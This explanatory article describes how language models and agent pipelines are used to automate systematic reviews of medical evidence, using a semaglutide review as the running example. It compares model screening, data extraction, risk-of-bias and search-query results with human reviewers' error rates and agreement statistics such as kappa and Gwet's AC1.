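# Automating systematic reviews of medical evidence with language models, and checking them against expert reviewers

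## What a systematic review involves and why it is being automated

A systematic review finds, judges and combines all the research on a question, using a method fixed in advance. Doctors rely on these reviews because none of them can read every trial of every drug, and because anyone who reads only some of the trials may unknowingly choose the ones that support what they already believe. Panels that write treatment guidelines start from systematic reviews. The reviews also inform decisions about drug licensing and insurance, as Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins (2024) note in *Chapter 1* of Cochrane's handbook. Cochrane is an international network of researchers that has published reviews of health treatments since 1995, and many reviewers outside it follow its methods.

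Systematic reviews are slow, and much of the work is reading. Language models (AI systems trained on text, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini) can now read a trial report and answer questions about it, so researchers have tried them on nearly every step of a review.

### One question, from protocol to guideline

Semaglutide is a drug that mimics a gut hormone and reduces appetite. In October 2025, twelve authors answered the question of whether it helps adults with obesity lose weight, and what harm it does, in Cochrane's *Is semaglutide an effective weight-loss treatment for adults living with obesity*.

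The semaglutide team published its protocol, the plan for the review, in September 2022. A protocol states the question, the methods and the planned analyses before the reviewers collect the studies. Lasserson and colleagues say the main reason for writing the rules down first is that someone who already knows which trials came out well can easily write rules that fit those trials. The team later changed its plan and registered the changes in February 2025, two months after its last search. Readers can compare the versions.

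The core of the protocol is the eligibility criteria, which reviewers usually set out under four headings known by the initials PICO:

- Population: adults living with obesity.
- Intervention: semaglutide.
- Comparator: a placebo, lifestyle changes or another weight-loss drug.
- Outcome: weight loss, unwanted effects, obesity-related illness, quality of life and death, over 6 to 24 months and over longer periods.

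The team then searched four databases of medical research and two registries where researchers record trials. Registries matter because a trial with a disappointing result may never reach a journal. For the same reason, Cochrane tells reviewers not to restrict a search by language or by whether a study was published.

A search returns many more records than are relevant, so reviewers screen them in two stages, first by title and abstract and then by full text. A narrower review, *Efficacy and safety of semaglutide on weight loss*, shows the typical pattern. Its search found 474 records, and 279 remained after duplicates were removed. The reviewers excluded 251 of those based on titles and abstracts, read the other 28 in full, and kept eight trials with 4,567 participants. They also excluded papers that were not in English, a practice Cochrane's rules discourage. The Cochrane review, which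 asked a broader question, included 18 trials with 27,949 participants.

In the next step, data extraction, the reviewers copy each trial's design, participants and results into a structured table. One trial often produces several papers, and the reviewers have to recognise them as one trial, or they will count the same patients twice.

Reviewers also judge each trial's risk of bias, the chance that flaws in its design, conduct or reporting have distorted its result. For randomised trials, which assign people to treatments by chance, the current Cochrane tool is RoB 2. In *Weight Loss Effects of Once-Weekly Semaglutide 2.4 mg in Adults*, the reviewers applied it to nine trials and rated seven as low risk. They had "some concerns" about the other two, one because participants and doctors knew who was getting which drug, and the other because the report did not make clear how the researchers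 had randomised people.

A meta-analysis statistically combines trial results into an average that gives more weight to more precise trials. One meta-analysis of seven trials in people without diabetes (3,842 participants) found that semaglutide reduced body weight by 11.57 percentage points more than placebo, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.19 to 12.94. In people with diabetes, the difference was only 6.34 points. If a reviewer mixed up the two groups when extracting the data, the resulting average would not be accurate for either group.

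Finally, the reviewers rate how certain the whole body of evidence is. The standard system, GRADE, runs from high to very low. *The safety and efficacy of semaglutide in people with schizophrenia spectrum disorders* lists the five grounds for marking evidence down: risk of bias, inconsistency between studies, indirectness (the studies address a slightly different question), imprecision and publication bias. The Cochrane reviewers were very confident that people lose more weight on semaglutide than on placebo. They wrote only that the loss "probably" continues beyond 24 months, for which they had two trials, and they warned that the manufacturer had been involved in 17 of the 18 trials.

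The World Health Organization (WHO) paid for that review, and in December WHO (2025) issued its first guideline on this class of drugs for obesity. According to WHO's summary of its methods, a group of researchers, clinicians, ethicists and people living with obesity wrote the recommendations using GRADE. The group accepted that the drugs work but made the recommendation conditional, mostly for reasons a meta-analysis could not supply: thin long-term data, the price, unprepared health systems and the risk of unequal access.

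### Why two people do the same work

Cochrane will not publish a review by a single author. Cochrane's *Selecting studies to include in the review* requires at least two people to decide independently whether each study qualifies. A second person is desirable but not mandatory for the first pass through titles and abstracts. Duplication reduces mistakes and prevents one person's biases from determining which studies are included.

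The gain from adding a second reviewer depends on how independent the two reviewers' errors are. If each misses 10% of the relevant studies and their errors are unrelated, both will miss only 1% of the studies. In practice the gain is smaller, because a vague abstract will mislead both reviewers, and it shrinks further if one can see the other's answer before deciding.

When the two reviewers disagree, they discuss it, and if they still can't agree, a third author decides. Cochrane's *Selecting studies* (2022), a set of training slides, recommends agreeing on this procedure and trying out the criteria on a few papers first, since disagreement over a paper often reveals a gap in the criteria. The manual of JBI, another organisation that sets review methods, gives the same procedure for disagreements in *4.2.6 Selection of studies*. In the schizophrenia review, no third person was needed for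 the risk-of-bias ratings because the two researchers agreed on all of them, but they had only three trials to rate, and experts often agree much less.

### How long a review takes, and how long it lasts

The most quoted figure for how long a review takes comes from Borah and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of the time and workers needed to conduct systematic reviews*. They sampled 195 finished reviews from PROSPERO, an international register of planned reviews, and found a mean of 67.3 weeks from registration to publication, with five authors on average. The reviews' searches returned between 27 and 92,020 records, of which an average of 2.94% were included. The 67 weeks are probably an underestimate, because Borah and colleagues drew their sample in July 2014 and the register had opened only in 2011, so the sample could not have included a review that needed four years. For Cochrane reviews,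 *Study-based registers reduce waste in systematic reviewing* cites an older median of 2.4 years from protocol to publication, and the semaglutide review took about three years.

These are calendar times, and the hours of work are harder to determine. *A new taxonomy was developed for overlap across 'overviews of systematic reviews'* repeats a 1999 estimate of 1,139 hours per meta-analysis. *PARIS* (Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) cites a formula-based estimate of about $141,000 in staff costs for one review.

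Automating the screening of titles and abstracts would save only part of this work. *Reducing waste in collection of quality-of-life data through better reporting* gives screening speeds of 120 to 308 titles and abstracts an hour. At those speeds, a review with 7,000 records would take two people a combined 45 to 117 hours of tedious work, at most about a tenth of the 1999 estimate. In *Resource use during systematic review production varies widely*, Nussbaumer-Streit, Ellen and colleagues (2021) gathered 34 studies of where the effort goes. Selecting studies, extracting data and appraising them all took a lot of effort, but so did project management and administration, which faster reading would do little to shorten. Cruz and colleagues describe how experienced teams with good conventional tools had already completed a full review in two weeks by 2020, so a good part of the 67 weeks is probably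 waiting and coordination.

New studies continue to appear while a review is being completed and published. McDonald, Turner and colleagues (2023), in *Are COVID-19 systematic reviews up to date and can we tell?*, measured the time between a review's last search and its publication. For reviews on subjects other than COVID-19, the median was 253 days, and 29% took a year or more. Authors and journals can work faster when they have to, since the median for COVID-19 reviews was 91 days.

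*How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (Shojania et al., 2007) followed 100 reviews and looked for signals that each needed updating. A new result counted as a signal if it changed statistical significance, changed the size of a main effect by at least half, or would alter a clinical decision. The median review went 5.5 years without a signal, but 23% had one within two years, and 7% had one before they were published.

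Reviewers do not keep their reviews up to date. In *The epidemiology of systematic review updates*, Bastian, Doust and colleagues (2019) tracked 177 Cochrane reviews and found that, at the end of 2018, half had gone seven years or more without an update. Cochrane had originally expected to update every review annually. The best reason not to be alarmed is in the same paper, which reports that when authors updated those reviews in 2003, the conclusions changed in a major way in only 2.8% of them. This is consistent with the findings of Shojania and colleagues, who counted much smaller changes. Faster updating would matter a great deal for a few reviews and very little for most, and nobody can be sure beforehand which reviews would benefit.

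### How to score a tool

Researchers test a tool by comparing its answers with a reference standard, a set of answers that usually comes from experts. In screening, each decision falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is a relevant record that the tool keeps, and a false negative (FN) is a relevant record that it rejects. A true negative (TN) is an irrelevant record that it rejects, and a false positive (FP) is an irrelevant record that it keeps.

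In *LUMEN*, Huang and Lin (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 screen 4,314 records, 38 of which experts had labelled as relevant. At the more inclusive of two settings, the model kept 36 of the 38 and correctly rejected 94.0% of the other records. The other figures below are calculated from these.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning in screening | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (recall) | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of relevant records kept | 36/38 = 94.7% |
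| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | Share of irrelevant records rejected | about 4,019/4,276 = 94.0% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of kept records that are relevant | about 36/293 = 12.3% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | Share of all decisions that are right | about 4,055/4,314 = 94.0% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | Harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity | about 72/331 = 0.22 |

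Accuracy is nearly useless for this task. Almost no records are relevant, so a tool that rejected every record would be 99.1% accurate but find no studies. Precision depends on the proportion of relevant records. If half the test records were relevant, precision would be about 94% instead of 12%, even with the same sensitivity and specificity. F1 has the same problem, and it also treats a missed trial and a wasted minute of reading as equally bad. Reviewers consider a missed trial worse, because they can discard a false positive at the full-text stage, but nobody rechecks a record the tool has rejected. Sensitivity is therefore the most important measure, followed by specificity, which measures the work saved.

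All five numbers depend on the reference standard being right. Each of Huang and Lin's two test sets contained one "relevant" study that every arrangement of models missed. They suspect these studies are borderline cases under the criteria, in which case two careful experts might also have disagreed about them.

### From text classifiers to agents

Automation began well before language models, with text classifiers. A developer collects thousands of records that people have already labelled, and the classifier learns which words and phrases go with each label. It then scores each new record, and the user chooses the cut-off. Littlewood, McCool and colleagues (2025), in *PP19 Time And Cost Savings Of Machine Learning And Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe one such tool, built on a Cochrane dataset, that picks out randomised trials. Its "sensitive" setting lets more records through and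 misses fewer trials, and its "precise" setting does the reverse. This works because the question of whether a study is a randomised trial is the same in every review. Nobody has thousands of labelled examples for a question specific to one review, such as whether a paper concerns adults with obesity who took semaglutide.

Active learning gets around the shortage by training the program while the reviewer screens. Each time the reviewer labels some records, the program retrains on them and moves the remaining records most likely to be relevant to the top of the list. ASReview and Rayyan brought the method to ordinary review teams. It saves labour only if the reviewer stops before reading every record, but the reviewer then cannot know how many relevant studies remain unread. *An evaluation of DistillerSR's machine learning-based prioritization tool for title/abstract screening* tested the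 method on ten finished reviews with 69,663 records, whose relevant records were already known. It compared the reading needed to find 95% of the relevant records with the reading needed to find them all.

RobotReviewer, from 2016, automated part of the risk-of-bias judgement for clinical trials. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) cites a 2022 survey in which 89% of respondents had used an automation tool, most often for screening, but frequently stopped using them. The biggest barrier was that respondents did not know how well a given tool performed.

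A general language model can screen records without labelled examples. The reviewer pastes in the eligibility criteria as the protocol words them, adds a record, and asks whether it qualifies and why. The same model can also extract results from a paper or answer the RoB 2 questions about it, tasks that once needed separate programs with separate training data. Without labelled examples, the model relies on the wording of the criteria to decide what qualifies. Cruz and colleagues cite a test of 18 language models on three reviews in which the amount of labour saved depended strongly on how the reviewers had phrased the criteria.

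An agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as search or code. Cruz and colleagues distinguish a workflow, where the developer sets the order of steps, from an agent, which chooses its own next step. Many systems mix the two. In Huang and Lin's pipeline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 turns the PICO question into a search strategy. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini screen the results separately, and Claude settles their disagreements, as a third reviewer does for two human reviewers. Other steps extract the data, run the statistics in ordinary software and draft the paper. The median cost in model fees for a whole review was $22.65 at March 2026 prices, excluding the time researchers spend framing the question, checking the output and deciding what it means.

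## How far expert reviewers err and disagree

A tool's score is only as trustworthy as the expert answers in the reference standard. Some expert errors are slips that anyone can settle by going back to the paper, such as overlooking a relevant abstract or copying a standard error into the column for standard deviations. Reviewers also differ in judgement. Two careful people can agree that a tenth of the patients in a trial dropped out but disagree about whether that matters, and the trial report doesn't contain the answer.

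### Studies that screeners miss

The best evidence on screening comes from a randomised trial, *Single reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent relevant studies* (2020). The researchers recruited 280 people through Cochrane Crowd, an online platform for sorting research records, trained them briefly, and gave each person 100 abstracts on either a drug or a public health topic. They judged the answers against two published reviews. About 12 people screened each abstract, so the researchers could compare single screeners with pairs.

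A single screener missed 13.4% of the relevant studies (sensitivity 86.6%, 95% confidence interval 80.6 to 91.2), and a pair missed 2.5% (sensitivity 97.5%). If the two people's errors had been unrelated, the pair would have missed 1.8% (13.4% of 13.4%), so the second person provided most of the benefit of a fully independent check. However, specificity fell from 79.2% with one screener to 68.7% with two, which means more irrelevant papers to read in full.

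People recruited through a crowd platform may screen worse than a professional team. *Successful incorporation of single reviewer assessments during systematic review screening* found that a single reviewer would have missed 9% of eligible studies across a large and varied collection of real reviews. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews* cites a median of 5%, with a range of 0 to 58%. The range is more worrying than the median because a team that relies on single reviewers can't tell where in it they fall. Of two earlier studies the paper cites on whether the missed papers mattered, one found no change in conclusions and the other found substantial changes in three of six cases. *Text mining to support abstract screening for knowledge syntheses* collected three older benchmarks in which individual screeners' sensitivity ranged from 47% to 90%, though 64 of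 the 74 screeners were students. Pairs of screeners missed an estimated 1% at most.

Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues (2020), in *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews*, examined 25 reviews by one American centre, with 139,467 records. They counted a screener's decision as an error if it didn't match the final list of included studies. By this measure, the error rate was 10.76% overall and ranged from 5.76% to 21.11% between clinical areas. They suggest that a tool with a similar error rate might be good enough to replace one of two screeners.

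The 10.76% counts both wrongful exclusions and wrongful inclusions, so it is not the share of relevant studies missed. The final reviews included 5.48% of the records, and at least one of the two screeners must have kept each of those. At most half of the decisions on these records were therefore wrongful exclusions, or about 2.7% of all decisions. The other errors, at least eight points or roughly three quarters of the total, must be records that a screener kept and the team later rejected on reading the full text. Screeners do this deliberately when an abstract is vague. The count also leaves out any study that both screeners wrongly rejected, because, as Wang and colleagues point out, such a study gets no further review. A tool that misses 11% of relevant studies probably does much worse than the pairs of screeners in these reviews did.

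### Errors in extracted data

Tahmasebi and colleagues say that around 15% of extracted data items contain errors, most of them minor. They cite *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017), a review that found six studies and did not combine them into an overall rate. The closest match to the 15% figure is one experiment in which reviewers with different amounts of experience extracted data from the same trials. The median share of inaccurate items was between 13.6% and 15.7%, depending on the group. Another 10% to 12% of items were missing, for a total error rate of about 25%. The 15% figure is therefore fair for wrong values in that experiment, but it leaves out omissions.

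The other studies counted errors per review or per meta-analysis, which gives higher numbers. In one, a statistician checked the reviews of a Cochrane group and found errors in half of them. Nearly a quarter of the errors were misreadings, such as taking a standard error for a standard deviation. All the errors changed the numbers, but none changed a review's conclusions. The number of reviews is uncertain. Mathes and colleagues give 42 in their text and 34 in their table, while *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews*, which apparently describes the same research, reports errors in 20 of 34 reviews (59%).

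In another study, researchers re-extracted data from two trials in each of 27 published meta-analyses. They expressed each result as a standardised mean difference, which is the gap between treatment and control divided by the standard deviation, and counted a discrepancy of more than 0.1 as an error. In 63% of the meta-analyses, the published result for at least one of the two trials was wrong. The researchers recalculated ten of the affected meta-analyses and found that the pooled result was off by more than 0.1 in seven.

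Many of these "errors" are choices about which result to extract. A trial may report pain at six weeks, three months and a year, on two scales, for all patients and for those who finished treatment. In the hip replacement case study, researchers compared their own extraction of eight trials with two other reviews of the same trials. According to Mathes and colleagues' table, the other reviewers selected a different result for 8% to 42% of items, depending on the outcome, and recorded an inaccurate value for 8% to 17%. The researchers treated their own review as correct, so some of the "wrong" selections may have been reasonable. The pooled relative risks differed by no more than 0.05.

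Reviewers' choices can have larger effects when the outcome is a score on a scale. Mathes and colleagues describe another study in which reviewers independently extracted data from the same trials. Their results agreed to within 0.1 standard deviations for only 53% of trials and 31% of meta-analyses. In one in ten meta-analyses, the results differed by at least one standard deviation, more than the 0.8 conventionally considered a large treatment effect.

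Experience helps reviewers less than one might expect. In the experiment behind the 15% figure, the most experienced reviewers made about as many errors as the least experienced, though they worked faster. In the study of scale outcomes, experienced methodologists agreed with one another on 61% of trials, and PhD students agreed on 46%. Perhaps experience teaches reviewers which result to choose but doesn't help them copy numbers more accurately.

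Having one person extract data and another check it produced 21.7% more errors than having two people extract independently, but it saved 49 minutes on average, and the pooled results barely differed. Mathes and colleagues recommend training and detailed written instructions, but in a search that ran to December 2016, they found no study that had tested the effect of training on extraction errors.

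### Kappa, AC1 and AC2

For risk of bias and certainty there is usually no correct answer to check against, so researchers measure how often reviewers agree. The simplest measure is the share of items on which they give the same rating. It can be high for uninteresting reasons: two people who each rate 90% of trials "low risk" will agree most of the time even if neither reads the trials. Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

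κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. By a common convention, values up to 0.20 count as slight agreement, up to 0.40 as fair, up to 0.60 as moderate, and up to 0.80 as substantial.

Suppose that two reviewers rate 100 trials as follows.

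| | Reviewer B: low | Reviewer B: high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: low | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| Reviewer A: high | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 84 + 4 = 88 trials, so Pₒ = 0.88. Pₑ is the agreement we would expect if each reviewer assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Both would pick "low" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and "high" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so Pₑ = 0.82. Then κ = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33, which is only "fair" by the convention above, even though the reviewers agree on 88% of trials.

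The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a different correction, AC1. It has the same form as kappa, but for two categories it sets Pₑ to 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of trials that the reviewers put in one category. Here Pₑ = 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and AC1 = (0.88 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.85.

Kappa is 0.33 and Gwet's coefficient is 0.85 only because they use different estimates of chance agreement, Pₑ. As ratings become more lopsided, kappa's estimate rises, on the assumption that two people who nearly always choose "low" will often match by luck. Gwet's estimate falls, on the assumption that people guess only on hard cases and that lopsided ratings indicate few hard cases. If each reviewer had rated half the trials "high" and they had still agreed on 88%, Pₑ would be 0.5 under both formulas and both coefficients would be 0.76.

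Kappa reflects a real problem in this example, although researchers often present AC1 as the cure for kappa's odd behaviour. The two reviewers agreed on only four of the 16 trials that at least one of them rated "high", so they are not reliable at finding bad trials. If reviewer A were replaced by someone who rated every trial "low" without reading it, raw agreement with B would rise to 90% and AC1 would rise to 0.89, but kappa would drop to 0. Anyone reporting AC1 should therefore print the full table of ratings beside it.

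AC2 extends AC1 to ordered categories by giving partial credit for near misses. RoB 2 has three ratings: low risk, some concerns and high risk. Under a linear scheme, a disagreement between "low" and "some concerns" gets half credit, and one between "low" and "high" gets none. Without partial credit, AC2 is the same as AC1. Kappa also has a weighted version, but an unweighted kappa differs from an AC2 with partial credit in how it treats both chance and near misses.

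In *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026) report kappa and AC2 for four models, tested between March and May 2025 against published RoB 2 ratings of 100 trials. Gemini Flash 2.0 scored highest on both measures, with a kappa of 0.13 and an AC2 of 0.45, but it identified only 5% of the trials that the human reviewers had rated high risk. ChatGPT o3 identified 55% of those trials, although its kappa was 0.06 and its AC2 was 0.17.

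### Agreement on risk of bias

Reviewers using RoB 2 answer questions in five domains to reach a rating for each domain and one overall. In *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)* (Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues, 2020), four people independently applied it to 70 randomly chosen trials. Their agreement on the overall rating, measured with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.24). A conference abstract by the same team, *Reliability and applicability of the revised Cochrane 'Risk of bias' tool*, describes the raters as having medium to high expertise, but they had done no practice round to align their ratings.

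The raters agreed most on the randomisation process (0.45), where much depends on whether the paper describes an adequate method. They agreed least on departures from the intended treatment (0.04, for trials that measured the effect of being assigned to a treatment). They blamed their disagreements on unfamiliar terms, the wording of the questions and their limited knowledge of the medical subjects.

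Agreement varies similarly across the items in Cochrane's older tool. *Agreement between the Cochrane risk of bias tool and Physiotherapy Evidence Database* looked at 74 trials that two different reviews had each rated. Kappa was 0.82 for whether the researchers had concealed the next treatment assignment from the people enrolling patients, and −0.04 for whether patients and staff knew who was getting which treatment. Kappa can be low even when reviewers mostly agree, if they rate nearly every trial alike. That may partly explain the second figure, since patients usually know whether they are getting physiotherapy.

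*Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* reports a kappa of 0.02 between the original Cochrane reviewers and an outside panel for the overall rating. Most of the disagreement came from 45 trials that the Cochrane reviewers rated "high" risk and the panel rated "unclear". A rule for handling details missing from a paper could probably have prevented much of it.

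Review teams seem to disagree a lot about risk of bias, even though two people have usually discussed each team's published ratings. *Real‐world evaluation of interconsensus agreement of risk of bias tools* (Saadi, Hasan and colleagues, 2024) identified 171 studies that at least two reviews had rated for the same outcome using ROBINS-I, the Cochrane tool for studies without randomisation. The reviews gave the same overall rating 63% of the time, with a kappa of 0.40 and a Gwet coefficient of 0.53. When rating how the researchers had measured the outcome, the reviews agreed 56% of the time, with a kappa of 0.13 and a Gwet coefficient of 0.46.

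Written guidance helps more. *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2)* (Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues, 2022) reports on a review of 16 trials of cannabis for multiple sclerosis. Four raters first tried RoB 2 on five of the trials, and their kappa was −0.15. They then wrote instructions on how to answer each question for this condition and treatment. The practice round and the writing took about 40 hours. With the instructions, kappa rose to 0.11 on the first five trials and was 0.42 on the other 11, and the average time per trial fell from 168.5 minutes to 41.

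The improvement from −0.15 to 0.42 has several possible causes. The 11 later trials may have been easier, and the raters had practised by then. The gain was smaller on the first five trials, which the raters had discussed while writing the instructions. I still expect guidance to account for a good part of the improvement, because many of the disagreements in these studies are about rules that a team can set in advance.

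Agreement among reviewers also doesn't show that their ratings are accurate. Another team could write different instructions and agree just as well on different ratings. A model that wasn't given the instructions would be scored lower for not following them.

### Agreement on certainty

Trained raters agree more when they use GRADE, the system for rating a whole body of evidence, than when they go by overall impression. Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013), in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, asked ten research-methods students and 15 members of the group that develops GRADE to rate the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. Everyone had completed two training exercises. Reliability for two raters rose from 0.31 to 0.66 among the students and from 0.27 to 0.72 among the GRADE members. It did not improve further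 when pairs of raters discussed the evidence and submitted a joint rating.

These coefficients seem to give higher values than kappa would. They rise to between 0.74 and 0.84 with three or four raters, about the increase expected if they measure the reliability of the raters' average rating. If so, the reliability of a single rater using GRADE is only about 0.5.

Results from working reviews are less encouraging. Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012), in *From the Trenches*, had pairs of experienced reviewers grade the evidence in three of their own reviews. Kappa for the overall grade was 0.44 in a review of treatments for bronchiolitis, a lung infection in infants, and 0.18 in one of pain relief for hip fracture. In the third review, one rater had given every outcome the same grade, so the team reported raw agreement, which was 58%. Reviewers had the most trouble with precision, where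 kappa was about 0.2 in all three reviews. To judge whether an estimate is precise enough, a reviewer needs to know how large an effect would change a doctor's decision, and often nobody had set that threshold. Some reviewers also graded any outcome with at least one study "low" and kept "very low" for outcomes with none.

Berkman, Lohr and colleagues (2013), in *Interrater reliability of grading strength of evidence*, found that existing instructions for grading evidence may be sufficient for randomised trials in a meta-analysis. Experienced reviewers disagreed much more when they weighed trials together with observational studies, or when the studies measured an outcome in different ways.

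### The same question, different conclusions

Disagreements at each step of a review can add up to different conclusions. Boston University's *Differences in meta analyses conclusions depend on methods* describes a comparison of Cochrane meta-analyses with others on the same questions, in which 37.5% of the pairs had discrepant results. In some pairs, one meta-analysis showed a protective effect and the other showed no effect or harm. Results can differ because the teams found different studies, so these discrepancies are weak evidence about reviewers' judgement alone.

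*Comparison of two independent systematic reviews of trials* (Low, Ross and colleagues, 2017) describes a cleaner test, in which teams at the University of York and Oregon Health & Science University received the same patient-level data from 17 trials of rhBMP-2, a protein that surgeons use to help vertebrae fuse. Neither team saw the other's methods or findings until both had published. York pooled all types of surgery and found that the protein made successful fusion more likely (relative risk 1.14, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.25). Oregon analysed two types of surgery separately and got relative risks of 1.05 and 1.16, neither statistically significant. The teams' estimates were close, but splitting the patients widened Oregon's confidence intervals enough that they no longer ruled out no effect.

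The teams also differed on cancer. Oregon reported a relative risk of 3.45 at 24 months but warned that the cases were varied, while York did not report that time point. Neither team found a significant increase at 48 months. Both approaches were defensible, so a third team could not have settled the difference by checking the arithmetic.

Experts can disagree even when someone else has done all the analysis. Shrier, Boivin and colleagues (2008), in *The interpretation of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, gave eight researchers, who had all published reviews, the same series of evidence packages on intravenous magnesium after a heart attack. Across ten trials with 3,685 patients, the pooled odds of death were about a third lower with magnesium. Five of the eight considered the benefit proven, two were unsure and one disagreed. The next package added a trial of about 50,000 patients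 that had found no effect. One standard method of pooling now gave an odds ratio of 1.02, meaning no benefit, and another gave 0.65. Four researchers recommended magnesium and four did not, although one of the latter agreed that it worked.

### How a faulty reference standard distorts a score

On a question like the magnesium one, a tool will match half the experts whatever it answers. Where a right answer does exist, errors in the reference standard distort the score. If the reference for a yes/no task is wrong 15% of the time, a perfect tool scores 85%, because it disagrees with the reference on exactly those items. A tool that is right 95% of the time, with errors unrelated to the reference's, matches the reference when both are right (0.95 × 0.85 = 80.75%) and when both are wrong (0.05 × 0.15 = 0.75%), for a score of 81.5%. The five-point gap between the two tools shrinks to 3.5 points,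 and both look less accurate than they are.

Shared errors are worse, because they can make a less accurate tool score higher than a more accurate one. Suppose a third tool is right on 90% of items, and all its errors fall on items where the reference is also wrong. It matches the reference on the 85% of items where both are right and the 10% where both are wrong, so it scores 95%, ten points more than the perfect tool. This case is extreme, but a misleading abstract can lead a person and a model to make the same error.

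In screening, the effect of an expert error on a tool's score also depends on the type of error. If the experts wrongly included a study, a tool that rejects it has lower measured sensitivity. If they missed a relevant study, a tool that finds it is marked as having made a false positive, while a tool that also misses it is not marked down.

Nyrhi and colleagues note that trained people typically reach kappas of 0.15 to 0.20 with RoB 2, so variation in the human ratings might explain part of the models' low scores. It can't explain all of them, because the models gave "some concerns" and "high" more often than the published reviewers did, and random variation would not produce a consistent shift in one direction.

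### Consensus, adjudication and a human comparison

The usual remedy is for two experts to settle on the reference answers by consensus, as reviewers do within a review. This works well for catching slips, because one expert can point out a line the other overlooked. It helps much less with questions of judgement, as the results of Saadi and colleagues and Mustafa and colleagues suggest. A consensus answer also hides how hard the item was unless the researchers keep the original ratings.

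Adjudication brings in another expert to decide disputed items. *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance* tested an AI platform called ISLaR on 160 abstracts, and an additional researcher settled the 22 cases in which the human screeners disagreed. ISLaR differed from the resulting reference on 29 abstracts, including six of those 22. On the other 23, the screeners had agreed with each other, so adjudication did not cover them, although a second look at these abstracts could show that the screeners were wrong.

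A better design is to send every disagreement between the tool and the reference to an adjudicator who doesn't know which answer is the tool's, since an expert may favour an answer they know is a colleague's. But the adjudicator never sees items on which the tool and the reference made the same mistake. In the example above, perfect adjudication would raise the 95% tool's score from 81.5% to 95.75%, which is close to the truth. It would raise the 90% tool, whose errors are all shared, to 100%. Researchers can guard against such inflated scores by also sending the adjudicator a random sample of the items on which the tool and the reference agreed.

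When reviewers differ in judgement, no adjudicator can supply the true answer, so it is more informative to report the model's agreement with people alongside people's agreement with each other. A kappa of 0.15 between a model and an expert is poor if two experts reach 0.60 on the same trials, but about as good as can be expected if they reach 0.16. The comparison is fair only if everyone rates the same items with the same instructions and the researchers use the same coefficient throughout. Comparing a new model's kappa with the 0.16 from Minozzi and colleagues is not fair, because their raters worked on other trials. The developers of otto-SR, an agent system for whole reviews, included a human comparison group in their tests, but many researchers still take the human figure from an older paper.

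## Finding and screening studies

Nobody has a complete list of the research on a question, so researchers usually test a new search by counting how many of a finished review's included studies it retrieves.

A language model can write a query for a person to run in a database, or it can run the search itself and return a list of papers. Models write usable but incomplete queries. Tools that do the whole search miss many of the studies a review needs.

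### Drafting a database query

Databases such as PubMed accept Boolean queries, which combine search terms with AND and OR. The searcher divides the question into concepts, lists alternative terms for each, joins the alternatives with OR and joins the concepts with AND. A simple query for the semaglutide review might be:

(semaglutide OR Wegovy OR Ozempic) AND (obesity OR overweight OR "body weight") AND (randomized OR placebo)

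A record must match at least one term in every bracket. Leaving out a synonym can therefore lose studies, and so can adding a bracket, since a relevant abstract may not mention that concept. Good queries also use PubMed's standard subject headings (MeSH terms) to catch papers that use unusual wording.

Language models go through the same steps. *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (Nasser, 2026) prompts the model separately to break down the review's objective, write out the PICO elements, add synonyms and assemble the query. Average recall was 0.9 on part of one dataset. In *ReviewPilot* (2026), a multi-agent system, one agent writes the query and a search tool adapts it to each database's syntax. The tool also records the exact query, the settings, the number of results and any errors, which a review team needs to report its search.

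Wang, Scells and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed comparison with human searchers, in *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews*. They had ten models, from GPT-3.5 to o1, write queries for two collections of finished reviews, and ran them in PubMed with the original search dates. The human-written queries found 84% of the relevant records in one collection and 72% in the other. When models were given only the topic and instructions, o1 did best, finding 65% and 58%. Its queries were narrower. In the first collection, about one in nine of the records they returned was relevant, compared with one in 48 for the human queries.

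Some models did far worse. With this kind of prompt, GPT-4 never averaged more than 6% recall in the second collection. On a question about rabies vaccines, GPT-4 and two smaller models required records to mention "systematic review" or "meta-analysis". They had apparently used terms that described the review being written rather than the studies it needed.

Simple checks on a model's search queries help a lot. Wang, Scells and colleagues used software to reject queries that had unclosed brackets or returned no results, and had the model try again up to 20 times. With these checks, a GPT-3.5 model reached a recall of 51%, up from 14% in an earlier study that used the same model and prompt without them.

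Giving the model a known relevant study to work from also helps. GPT-3.5 reached 64% recall this way, but only with the best starting study, which the researchers picked afterwards. When they joined the queries from all the starting studies with OR, recall rose to 74%, slightly higher than the human searchers achieved, but only about one in 5,000 retrieved records was relevant.

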